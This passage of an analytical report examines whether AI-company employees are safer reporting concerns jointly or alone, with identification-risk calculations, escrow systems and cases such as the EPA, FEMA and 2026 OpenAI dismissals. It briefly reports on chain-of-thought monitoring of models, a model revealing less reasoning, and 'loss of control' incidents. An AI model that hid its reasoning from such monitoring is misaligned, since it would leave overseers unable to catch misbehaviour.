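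One dishonest server therefore can't open a report by releasing its piece early, or block a match by withholding it. If it sends a forged piece, the recipient can detect the forgery and identify the server. Even if enough servers conspired to rebuild a report, they would need the recipient's key to decrypt it. *Finding Safety in Numbers* also divides trust among several organisations, and a minority of them can't open an allegation early. It lets each person choose how many matching allegations are needed before theirs is revealed.

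These protections don't stop an employer from planting a report. A company that suspected a leak could have a loyal manager file a complaint under the heading a real report would probably use, then wait for a match. Requiring proof of employment wouldn't screen out the manager, who works there. If the escrow introduced matched people to each other, the manager would learn a name. Ayres and Unkovic prefer to send matched complaints straight to the authorities, partly to deter people from filing just to find out who else has complained. Under that system, the manager's false complaint would go to an investigator.

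### An escrow open to AI company staff

Staff at AI companies can already use Psst's escrow, which it calls the "safe". Psst opened it to technology and government insiders in January 2025, TIME reported. Users can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, or keep their information sealed until someone else deposits something similar. Psst now also lets them store a dated record privately in case they want to act later. When deposits match, Psst's lawyers ask each person whether they want advice on going forward together. Because depositors can decline, they have more control than they would with automatic forwarding, but a match may come to nothing.

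In the first version of Psst's system, users chose their employer and subject from menus, and a lawyer held the key that could decrypt their deposits. TIME noted that an opponent could sue Psst to try to get the key, and that legal privilege protects deposits only against those who respect the law. According to Jones, Psst's staff still matched deposits by hand in August 2025. Trapp describes the Harvard system as a prototype. Psst asks depositors a few questions so that its legal team knows whether to decrypt their information, which suggests that people at Psst can still decrypt it.

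Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, and 55 employees made deposits in the safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Psst had found at least one match, but co-founder Jennifer Gibson could not give details, so it is not publicly known whether the match involved an AI company. Fifty-five deposits from across the technology industry and government would rarely overlap, so the small number of matches is weak evidence of how well an escrow would work if hundreds of people at one company used it. But most people who came to Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away rather than wait for a match.

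### Few witnesses and urgent dangers

An escrow's chance of releasing reports depends heavily on how many people know the fact. Suppose the escrow needs two reports, and each person who knows would file with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If four people know, the chance that nobody files is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance that exactly one person files is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, which is also 41%. That leaves an 18% chance of a release. If forty people know, the chance of a release is 99.9%.

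| People who know | Chance of release if two reports are needed | Chance of release if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 3% |
| 6 | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 62% | 32% |
| 20 | 93% | 79% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The method is therefore weakest when few people know about a problem. If only six engineers saw a failed test, the escrow would have about a one in three chance of releasing their reports. The true chance may be lower, because people in a small group have more reason to fear being identified and may be less willing to file.

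An escrow could even make a fact that few people know less likely to come out. Suppose each of the four people would speak openly with probability 0.05 if there were no escrow. There would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them spoke, slightly higher than the escrow's chance of success when each person files with probability 0.2. With forty people, open reporting would succeed 87% of the time, and the escrow would clearly improve on that.

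Even a report that eventually finds a match may come too late. If one witness files every six months on average, the first report will be held for about six months before the second arrives. That delay may be acceptable for a long pattern of misleading statements, but not for a dangerous product that the company plans to release next week.

Supporters reply that an escrow can set a time limit or lower its threshold. Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor turn a sealed complaint into an open one whenever she liked, and the agent could remind her when a legal deadline approached. An escrow for safety concerns could ask the depositor after two weeks whether she wanted to go ahead alone, see a lawyer or keep waiting. It should not release her report automatically unless she had agreed beforehand, because that would make her the lone accuser she had tried not to be.

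With four witnesses, lowering the threshold from three reports to two raises the chance of a release from 3% to 18%. Lowering it to one would raise the chance to 59% if people were just as willing to file. They probably would not be, since each would again risk being the only one to speak.

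## The case against co-signing when few people could have signed

The fourth view is that witnesses who tire of waiting for a matching report usually shouldn't sign a joint statement instead if only a few people knew the fact. Each extra signature may make every signer easier to identify than one person who reported confidentially to a lawyer or regulator.

### How signatures change the odds

When some signers give their names, an employer can exclude them from its search for the anonymous signers. If *m* of the *N* people in the eligible pool sign by name and *a* others sign anonymously, an employer with no other information is looking for *a* people among the remaining *N* − *m*. Each of those people has a probability of *a*/(*N* − *m*) of having signed.

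Suppose four people at a company of 1,200 sign a general letter anonymously and nobody signs by name. The chance that any given employee signed is 4/1,200, or 0.3%, which is too low to help a manager identify the signers. Now suppose the statement describes something that only a team of twelve knew, and five of them sign openly and four anonymously. The chance that any given one of the other seven signed is 4/7, or 57%, so a manager who accused one of them would probably be right. The three who didn't sign would look as suspicious as the four who did.

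The table gives the probability for each remaining member of the team of twelve.

| Signed by name | One anonymous signer | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 100% |

If eight people sign by name and four anonymously, the employer can name all twelve, and the anonymous signatures hide nobody.

A named signature can also lower the chance that each remaining suspect signed, depending on what the named signer would have done otherwise. In the example with five named and four anonymous signers, if a colleague who had planned to stay out signs by name instead, the chance for each of the other six rises from 57% to 67%. If one of the four anonymous signers uses her name instead, the chance for each of the other six falls to 50%, because the employer has one fewer signer to find as well as one fewer suspect.

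Greater suspicion does not always make punishment more likely. An employer determined to dismiss one of the seven at random would give each of them a one in seven chance of losing their job, whether one or four of them had signed. Extra anonymous signers are dangerous when the employer wants to be fairly sure before it acts. A manager who would never dismiss an engineer on an 8% suspicion might do so at 57%. Most employers probably want to be fairly sure, since dismissing the wrong person loses them a useful employee and leaves the critic in place.

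An engineer from the same team who reports alone and anonymously faces a one in twelve chance of being identified. Her risk may be lower than that, because her employer may never learn that a regulator has received a confidential report. When a group publishes a statement, the employer knows there are anonymous signers to look for, and often how many.

Employers usually have other information too. If two of the seven were abroad when the test failed, the chance that each of the other five signed rises to 80%. Truthful denials have the same effect. When an innocent colleague understandably defends himself and convinces a manager that he did not sign, four signers remain among six suspects.

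### What a label gives away

In a letter of opinion, the pool of possible signers behind each anonymous entry depends mostly on the label beside it. In akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier*, 128 of the anonymous entries came from Anthropic, 67 from Google, 58 from OpenAI and 11 from Meta. Mistral, Imbue and humans&, three smaller AI companies, had one each.

Staff numbers for these companies are approximate and come from different dates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts Anthropic at about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Mint's *AI boom?* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* includes Mistral's own figure of 1,000 in May. SiliconANGLE's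 *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) reported in January that the first team at humans& had about 20 people. Built In's *Imbue*, an undated directory entry, lists 15 employees. The table applies the formula to these figures and excludes the named signers from the pools at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Label | Anonymous entries | Approximate staff | Chance for each unnamed employee |
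|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 128 | 5,300 | 2.6% |
| OpenAI | 58 | 4,500 | 1.4% |
| Mistral | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| humans& | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Imbue | 1 | 15 | 7% |

A single entry from a company is risky mainly when the company has few employees to suspect. The one entry from Mistral puts less suspicion on each employee there than the 128 from Anthropic put on each of Anthropic's. The estimates for the small companies may also be too high, since humans& has probably grown after raising $480 million, and the chance that a given Imbue employee signed would be only about 1.3% if the company had 75 employees. *Pacing the Frontier* was also a mild statement, and few employers would want to punish someone for signing it. A signer could be in real trouble if an organiser labelled the signers of an accusation in the same way.

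Organisers could fix this by using broader labels for small companies. If the list had put all three entries under "another AI company", and readers knew which companies that covered, the pool would have been about 1,035 people, each with a 0.3% chance of being one of the three signers. This would have protected the signers at the two smallest firms much better and the one at Mistral slightly worse. Readers would lose little, because naming a small firm beside one of 1,134 lines adds almost nothing to the letter's weight. The organiser would have to choose the label before publishing, since anyone could save a copy of the first version.

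A broader label does not help when the text itself narrows the pool, as an account of a failed test would.

### A secret with more keepers

The formula leaves out another weakness of joint anonymous statements. The signers often know about each other, so any one of them could expose the group by forwarding a draft to the wrong address, confiding in a friend or giving way under questioning. Suppose thirteen people take part, as on the June 2024 letter, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing the group. The 5% is illustrative, as nobody has measured the true figure. The chance that at least one of them exposes the group is then 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, compared with 19% for a group of four and 5% for a person acting alone.

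Real lapses are unlikely to be independent. If one insecure chat service would expose several members at once, their lapses overlap, and the chance of at least one is below 49%. But such a lapse might also give the employer the whole list.

The group can reduce the risk by not telling members who the others are. If only the organiser knows the other twelve, each of them relies only on herself and the organiser to keep her identity secret, and her chance of exposure falls to about 10%. The organiser gains nothing, because any of the twelve could still expose her. This arrangement is also hardly possible in a team of six who all watched the same test and eat lunch together.

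Recruiting also reveals the plan to more people than end up signing. An organiser who approaches eight colleagues to find four signers leaves four others who know about the plan and have refused to join it. They have less to lose if it comes out, though they may be loyal friends. With the same 5% chance for each person, exposure is 34% likely with eight people, compared with 19% with four. The organiser can't avoid this by asking only people who are certain to agree, because she usually has to ask to find out who they are.

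### Traces of recruitment

Recruiting colleagues creates far more traces than writing alone to a lawyer from home. The organiser may leave invitations, comments on a draft and a sudden run of meetings between people who rarely work together.

Employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an open letter criticising its leadership on 30 June 2025, and the agency began investigating within hours. Bogardus (2025) reconstructs the search from internal emails in *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter*. An official colour-coded 215 names and found that 160 belonged to current employees. The nonprofit that had helped organise the letter then removed the names from its website, but officials recovered them from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The agency searched signers' work computers and email accounts, and told employees to answer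 a survey about whether they had used federal resources to view and sign the letter. One of these employees told Inside Climate News, in *EPA Extends Leave and Demands Answers From Employees*, that they had signed at home one night on a personal device.

These employees had signed by name, so the EPA did not need to search their accounts to identify them. But such a search could expose other people, because a signer's mailbox may show whom she asked to join, who edited the text and who replied that they agreed but would rather stay anonymous. Delivering the letter also left a record, because one union steward emailed it to the agency's head. He confirmed to Bogardus that he had volunteered to send it.

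Two months later, employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent Congress a letter about cuts to disaster response. House Transportation Committee Democrats counted 34 public signers and 156 anonymous ones. In the following weeks, FEMA's misconduct investigators questioned signers to find out which colleagues had signed anonymously or distributed the letter, according to Bloomberg News' *FEMA Is Questioning Staff Who Signed Whistleblowing Letter* (2025). The investigators warned interviewees that they could lose their jobs if they refused to cooperate, and told them not to bring a lawyer. Senators Andy Kim and Gary Peters cited these reports in a letter asking a federal watchdog to investigate (U.S. Senate, 2025). CNN reported that the interviews also came with non-disclosure terms, although these did not override existing whistleblower protections. A signer who took the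 terms seriously might have hesitated to warn the others.

At an agency with thousands of employees, 156 anonymous signers would have been hard to find by elimination, so FEMA asked the named signers who they were. Named signers therefore make an anonymous colleague easier to identify, both because they shrink the pool of possible signers and because they may know who else signed. An organiser who mixes named and anonymous signatures should make sure that the named signers never learn who the anonymous ones are, so that they can't reveal them. The June 2024 letter ran less of this risk because most of its named signers had already left their employers.

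### The Kabul cable

Someone outside the employer can also seek a small group's document years later. On 13 July 2021, diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul sent Secretary of State Antony Blinken a cable warning him about the worsening situation in Afghanistan. They used the State Department's dissent channel, which lets officials send warnings or contrary views directly to its leaders (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Twenty-three officials reportedly signed the cable. The Taliban took Kabul the following month.

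The signers were anonymous to the public but not to Blinken's department. They used an internal procedure and probably did not expect Congress to see the cable. But members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee from both parties asked for it that August. After Michael McCaul, a Republican, became the committee's chairman, he asked again and then subpoenaed it in March 2023.

The main dispute was about the cable itself, though the signers' privacy also came up. Before he issued the subpoena, McCaul offered to read the cable without taking a copy and to let the department black out the signers' names. The department still refused, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Subpoenas Dissent Channel Cable, Response from State Department* (2023). The subpoena then dropped the offer about the names and demanded the cable "in unredacted form", according to the committee's *McCaul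 Presses Blinken to Comply With Subpoena*. The union for State Department staff warned that handing over the cable would discourage career employees from speaking frankly, Government Executive (2023) reported.

The department tried to satisfy the committee with summaries and a briefing, but McCaul called these insufficient and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress. Courthouse News reported that in May he agreed to pause enforcement after the department offered to show a partially redacted copy to him and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, at its headquarters. Later that month McCaul (2023) wrote to Blinken that the summaries gave an incomplete understanding of the documents, and that the subpoena covered the whole committee, "not merely its Chairman". By 8 June the department had allowed every member to see the cable, though it remained classified, according to the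 Washington Examiner's *‘Embarrassing’ Afghan dissent cable showed warnings ignored by Biden administration* (2023).

Blacking out names protects signers less when few people could have signed. The number of signers, their workplace and the date were all public. If, hypothetically, 100 people at the embassy could have signed, each would have a 23% chance of being one of the 23 signers, and if only 50 could have, the chance would be 46%. Redacting the names would not change these odds. Details in the text could narrow the pool further by showing which parts of the embassy the writers knew about. A summary hides more of those details, but McCaul objected that summaries also leave out what readers need.

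Signing jointly also makes it harder for the writers to decide what should happen to the document. The State Department cited as precedent for its refusal a cable sent in the 1970s by Tom Boyatt, a diplomat who had served in Cyprus. Boyatt told the committee that his cable should have been public. He could say that about his own cable, but none of the 23 Kabul signers could have agreed to publication on behalf of the other 22.

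### When the whole team signs by name

People who favour open signatures have a good answer to the problem of small numbers. If all twelve members of a team sign by name, the employer has nobody left to search for. It can still punish them, but dismissing the whole team would mean losing everyone who understands the work. Colleagues who didn't sign are also safer, because nobody is suspected of signing secretly.

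Signing openly also works if a few people decline. If ten of the twelve team members sign by name and the other two don't sign, there is no anonymous signer to find. But if one of those two signs anonymously, the employer will see a 50% chance that either of them is the signer, including the one who wanted no part in it. A small team that plans to sign openly should therefore accept only named signatures.

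Getting nearly everyone to sign is difficult. If each of twelve people has an independent 80% chance of signing by name, the chance that all of them sign is 7%, and the chance that at least ten do is 56%. For a team of six, the chance that everyone signs is 26%. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figures could be much higher or lower. The team of twelve could make its letter conditional on ten signatures, but if it fell short, everyone in such a small group might know who had been willing to sign.

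The threat to the employer also depends on the team's value. A company of 5,000 could lose twelve people and carry on, unless those twelve run something that nobody else can. It could also avoid a mass dismissal by moving team members to other projects one at a time. Even if the whole team signs, the signatures protect them only if they would stand by each other.

If a team cannot gather enough names, its members could report separately to the same lawyer or regulator. The recipient would still get several accounts, but the employer would not learn how many people had reported. Each person could leave out details that only she knew. If the regulator then questioned the company, the employer could still suspect the same twelve people, but it could not be sure that any of them had reported.

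## Whether employers punish groups less than individuals

The public record does not settle whether employers punish joint signers less often, or less harshly, than people who speak alone. Companies have mostly not punished the signers of very large letters. But in 2025 two US agencies suspended most of the employees who had signed critical letters by name, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside hundreds of colleagues. OpenAI said it dismissed them for other reasons.

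### What researchers have measured

There is very little research on whether employers punish groups less than individuals. Studies of whistleblowing usually treat each reporter as a separate case and don't record whether anyone else reported too. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and concluded that a whistleblower's circumstances at work may predict retaliation better than personal traits do. Those circumstances include colleagues' support, but the analysis gives no effect size for reporting jointly.

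A direct comparison would need many cases. Suppose employers retaliate against one in five people who report alone and one in ten who report with others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 200 people in each group who had reported similar things to similar employers. AI companies have had nowhere near that many public cases.

The nearest figures come from American union campaigns, in which groups of employees also act against their employer's wishes. In *Dropping the Ax*, Schmitt and Zipperer (2007) used official records of illegal dismissals to estimate that a worker who supported the union in a 2005 election campaign had about a 1.8% chance of losing their job for it. Assuming that employers target organisers and that organisers make up a tenth of union supporters, they calculated that nearly one organiser in five could expect to be dismissed.

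These percentages may not apply to a disclosure, because a union threatens an employer's wage bill rather than its secrets. The one-tenth share is also a guess. But the estimate shows that a group's average risk can be low even when a few of its members face a high risk.

### Six letters compared

The table covers letters from 2018 to 2026. The figures for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, come mainly from Associated Press reports at the time. The figures for the disaster agency FEMA are from House Democrats' count.

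| Letter | Signers | Share named | Employer's action | People affected | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Over 3,100 when it became public | All, to Google | No known dismissals for signing | None known | Google let the contract lapse |
| NIH staff, June 2025 | About 340 | 27% | No general discipline | One organiser, put on leave in November | No known ruling |
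| EPA staff, June 2025 | About 270 | 63% | Paid leave for 139, then some dismissals and unpaid suspensions | Named signers | Six appealed against dismissal in December 2025 |
| FEMA staff, August 2025 | 190 | 18% | Paid leave for about 30 | Named signers | FEMA reinstated 14 in December 2025, then suspended them again within hours |
| Google and OpenAI staff on military AI, February 2026 | 957 | About half | None publicly known | None known | No known ruling |
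| *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI signers only, July 2026 | 394 | 82% on the first day | None stated to be for signing | Three named signers, dismissed in October on other stated grounds | OpenAI stands by the dismissals |

The number of signers does little to predict punishment in these cases. The EPA letter had more named signers than the NIH letter, yet its signers fared much worse. Most of the letters whose signers went unpunished had very many signers, but the signers' employers also relied on scarce engineers, and *Pacing the Frontier* had the support of OpenAI's leaders.

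### The federal letters of 2025

The three federal letters are the best available test of whether anonymity protects a signer, because each had both named and anonymous signers. Within each letter, the signers had the same employer, text and date, and differed mainly in whether the agency could read their names.

On 3 July 2025, three days after the EPA letter appeared, the agency put 139 employees on leave. Its search of the list had found 160 current employees by name, so it suspended about 87% of the people it could identify. About 100 others had signed anonymously, and the agency is not known to have suspended any of them in that first round. FEMA acted faster, putting about 30 people on leave within roughly a day, though the list there had only 34 public names.

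At both agencies, named signers were almost certain to be suspended, while anonymous signers probably faced almost no risk at first. FEMA's later interviews, in which investigators pressed named signers to identify the others, could have raised that risk. An anonymous signer whom the agency quietly disciplined would also have had to give up anonymity to be counted among those punished.

Signing as a group may still have made the punishment milder. The EPA described the initial leave as non-disciplinary and kept paying the employees. In late August it dismissed some of them and suspended others without pay. Six of those dismissed appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Those six are about 4% of the 160 employees, though the agency may have dismissed others who didn't appeal. No employee sent the same letter alone, so it is unknown whether the agency would have dismissed a lone signer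 outright or ignored them.

At the NIH, 92 people signed a letter by name and about 250 others signed anonymously. Jay Bhattacharya, the director, said the letter contained misconceptions but called respectful dissent in science productive, and he later met some of the signers. The EPA's leaders, by contrast, responded to their staff's letter by saying they had a zero-tolerance policy for career staff who undermined the administration's agenda. The two letters appeared three weeks apart under the same president, so the attitude of each agency's leaders seems to have mattered more than the number of names.

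In November 2025, however, the NIH put Jenna Norton, a signer and lead organiser of the letter, on leave. She had also criticised the administration in interviews and at public events, so her signature was only one possible reason. Organisers who become the public face of a letter usually do many other things that could annoy an employer.

### Google from 2018 to 2026

The letter against Project Maven began as an internal petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It had more than 3,100 signatures when the New York Times published it in April 2018, and later about 4,000. Around a dozen employees resigned in protest. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Google could see who had signed, but there is no known case of it dismissing anyone for signing.

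The people who led the protests fared worse. Meredith Whittaker had helped organise opposition to Maven and, that November, a walkout by some 20,000 employees over Google's handling of sexual harassment. In April 2019 she told colleagues that Google had said she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics. Claire Stapleton, another walkout organiser, said her manager had told her she would be demoted. Google denied retaliating against either woman, and both left the company that year.

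That August more than a thousand Google employees signed a petition against working with US border agencies. In November Google dismissed four employees who had been active in staff protests, including Rebecca Rivers, who had helped create the petition. It did not dismiss the signers as a group. Google said the four had repeatedly broken its data-security rules, while they said it was punishing them for organising. OpenAI's critics made a similar accusation seven years later.

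There are no publicly known cases of retaliation against signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter on military AI. About half signed anonymously, so Google and OpenAI could not have punished everyone. Both companies also got their military contracts despite the letter, which gave them less reason to punish the signers.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three names appear on akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from July. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according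 to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers rely on a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out as it works, to catch misbehaviour. The Information's article also covered the design of OpenAI's models, one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation.

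Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

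The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. OpenAI said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has not published the details.

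Each of the three described a different reason.

- Korbak said the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he took this to imply he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied it, The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported.
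- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access in itself, which leaves open whether it objected to how Wang used that access.

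On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied leaking to The Information and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for how staff may work with external safety groups.

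By then the three no longer worked at OpenAI, so signing together could not protect them from dismissal. It let them rebut several rumours at once and make common requests while each gave a separate explanation. It may also have kept the company from discussing one of them in isolation as easily. But Korbak's signature gave readers who doubted Wang's account of the email no reason to trust it more, unless Korbak had seen the messages himself.

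OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said they tolerated good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the three researchers that keeping models monitorable would take an industry-wide commitment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

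An outsider can't tell who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to say little even if its decision was sound. It also had a reason to stay vague if the decision was unsound. By Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI told him which action led to his firing in 2024. He then told other people, which made the company look worse.

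### Why signing may have had nothing to do with it

Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. That is about 4% of the 10,473 employees on LinkedIn in the figures thezvi reproduces. If OpenAI had chosen three employees at random, the chance that all three had signed would be less than one in 10,000, which looks suspicious at first sight.

However, the three should be compared with other outspoken safety researchers, not with random employees. They worked on safety and had publicly voiced alarm about AI, so they were far more likely than most colleagues to sign such a statement. If, say, 70% of outspoken safety researchers at OpenAI signed, the chance that any three of them all signed is 0.7³, or 34%. Their work and views could therefore entirely explain the link between signing and dismissal.

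The company also had little reason to object to the signature itself, since it had endorsed the statement and its head of safety had signed it. None of the other 391 signers is known to have lost their job over it. If three signers did, that would be less than 1% of the total.

The three had much else in common that could explain the dismissals better. They had close contact with outside safety researchers, and they had pressed OpenAI not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Balesni had helped draft a proposal for AI companies to jointly commit to not building such models. He said that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. They had also criticised the company in public. Korbak once posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does"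 and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

None of the three has blamed the July signature. Korbak believed OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni believed the reason for his own dismissal was that he put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. If they are right, OpenAI retaliated against them for what they said at work rather than for adding their names to a list of hundreds.

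However, Korbak and colleagues say Wang coined the term "pacing", which the statement made popular. That makes it slightly more plausible that the company associated her with the campaign more than it did the other signers. This is still weak evidence, because executives who had signed were also using the word by September.

The case shows that belonging to a large group does not protect a signer against an accusation the group never addressed. The other signers had agreed that governments should prepare for a slowdown, but they had not agreed to defend a colleague whom the company accused of mishandling secrets. Most could not have known whether the accusation was true.

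### The effect on colleagues

The three say their dismissals have frightened the people they used to work with. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to staff was that anyone who did so "could be next, without being told why". She later posted on X that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

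This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. thezvi observed that current employees said almost nothing in public about the dismissals at first. They may have been afraid, but they may also have believed the company or followed instructions not to comment on a personnel matter.

The dismissals are likely to make other researchers more cautious even if OpenAI acted fairly. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Researchers can follow a clear rule, such as a ban on Signal, but if they know only that three colleagues lost the company's trust, they may avoid outside auditors altogether, even when the rules allow contact. Disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice in Silicon Valley,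 also now look riskier for people planning a co-signed disclosure.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules for such contacts. The dismissals had already caught lawmakers' attention, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In November California sued OpenAI over its safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

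On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. This partly met the first request in the joint letter and eased the authors' fear that their dismissals would end METR's role. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The assessors couldn't access the company's Slack, and OpenAI limited which employees they could talk to. All three former researchers objected that the arrangement would let the company hide things easily.

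Under one of the terms, Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, can't publish a finding based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An employee who confides in an assessor therefore can't be sure the public will hear what they said, and may decide it isn't worth the risk.

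### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of Anthropic's named signers of the July statement, which made no accusations, but in September he resigned publicly and alone. He had worked on model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies by name. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly."

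Coxon told the New York Times that his decision to give up his job had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped", according to The Irish Times. METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in helped lead him to it. Korbak, one of the people who later lost their jobs, had contributed to those findings as OpenAI's technical contact for the work.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but Nolan thought Coxon's case unusual because senior people still at Anthropic soon backed him publicly. They included Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI models. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay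 calling for AI companies to slow down.

Coxon gave up his job before he spoke, which left his employer, Anthropic, with much less to take away. Because Anthropic did not dismiss him, a count of retaliation would record him as a lone speaker whom nobody punished, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni would appear as three joint signers who lost their jobs. A careless researcher might conclude from this that speaking alone is safer. A fair comparison would have to count resignations as losses from speaking, except those that people would have made anyway.

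### Why the cases mislead

If safe letters attract more signers, as the sceptic argues, that alone could produce the pattern in these cases. Suppose employers punish 1% of the signers of any mild letter and 20% of the signers of any harsh one, however many people sign. If a typical mild letter attracts a thousand signers and a harsh one ten, large groups will seem twenty times safer than small ones, even though size has no effect.

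OpenAI's letter of November 2023 shows how misleading it can be to compare signers with non-signers. Nearly all the staff signed it, but Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike appear not to have signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. All four left the company within six months, though only Aschenbrenner was dismissed. Their departures don't show that signing would have kept them there, because people with doubts about the leadership were both less likely to sign and more likely to leave. Transformer was also writing about people who had left, so its list excludes any non-signers who stayed and did well.

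The bias can also go in the opposite direction. People may seek co-signers mainly when they expect trouble, in which case groups would suffer more retaliation than individuals because their disclosures were riskier. Lone reporters who lose their jobs and sue also make the news far more often than those whose managers thank them and fix the problem.

The EPA's 139 suspensions are also weaker evidence of how employers behave than their number suggests, because they all resulted from one decision by the agency's leaders. The absence of retaliation can be equally weak evidence. None of the seven named signers of the June 2024 letter is known to have suffered retaliation, but even if each had faced an independent 35% risk, there would have been about a 5% chance that all seven escaped it.

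Quiet retaliation is even harder to count. Suppose a company normally promotes 20% of its engineers in a year but promotes only 15% of those who signed a letter. If 300 engineers signed, 45 would be promoted instead of the expected 60, a gap large enough for a statistician to suspect more than chance. If twelve signed, the expected difference would be less than one promotion, which nobody could distinguish from chance. A large group can therefore detect harm that a small one could not, if its members are willing to compare their pay and promotions. Individual signers may never know why they were passed over, and the employer usually owns the personnel records that could show the reason.

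Even with good records, an average punishment rate for everyone who signed a letter can hide a much higher risk to its organisers. SpaceX dismissed employees who had helped write and circulate a staff letter in 2022, while most people who had only signed it kept their jobs.

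## Whether the law protects a group better than an individual

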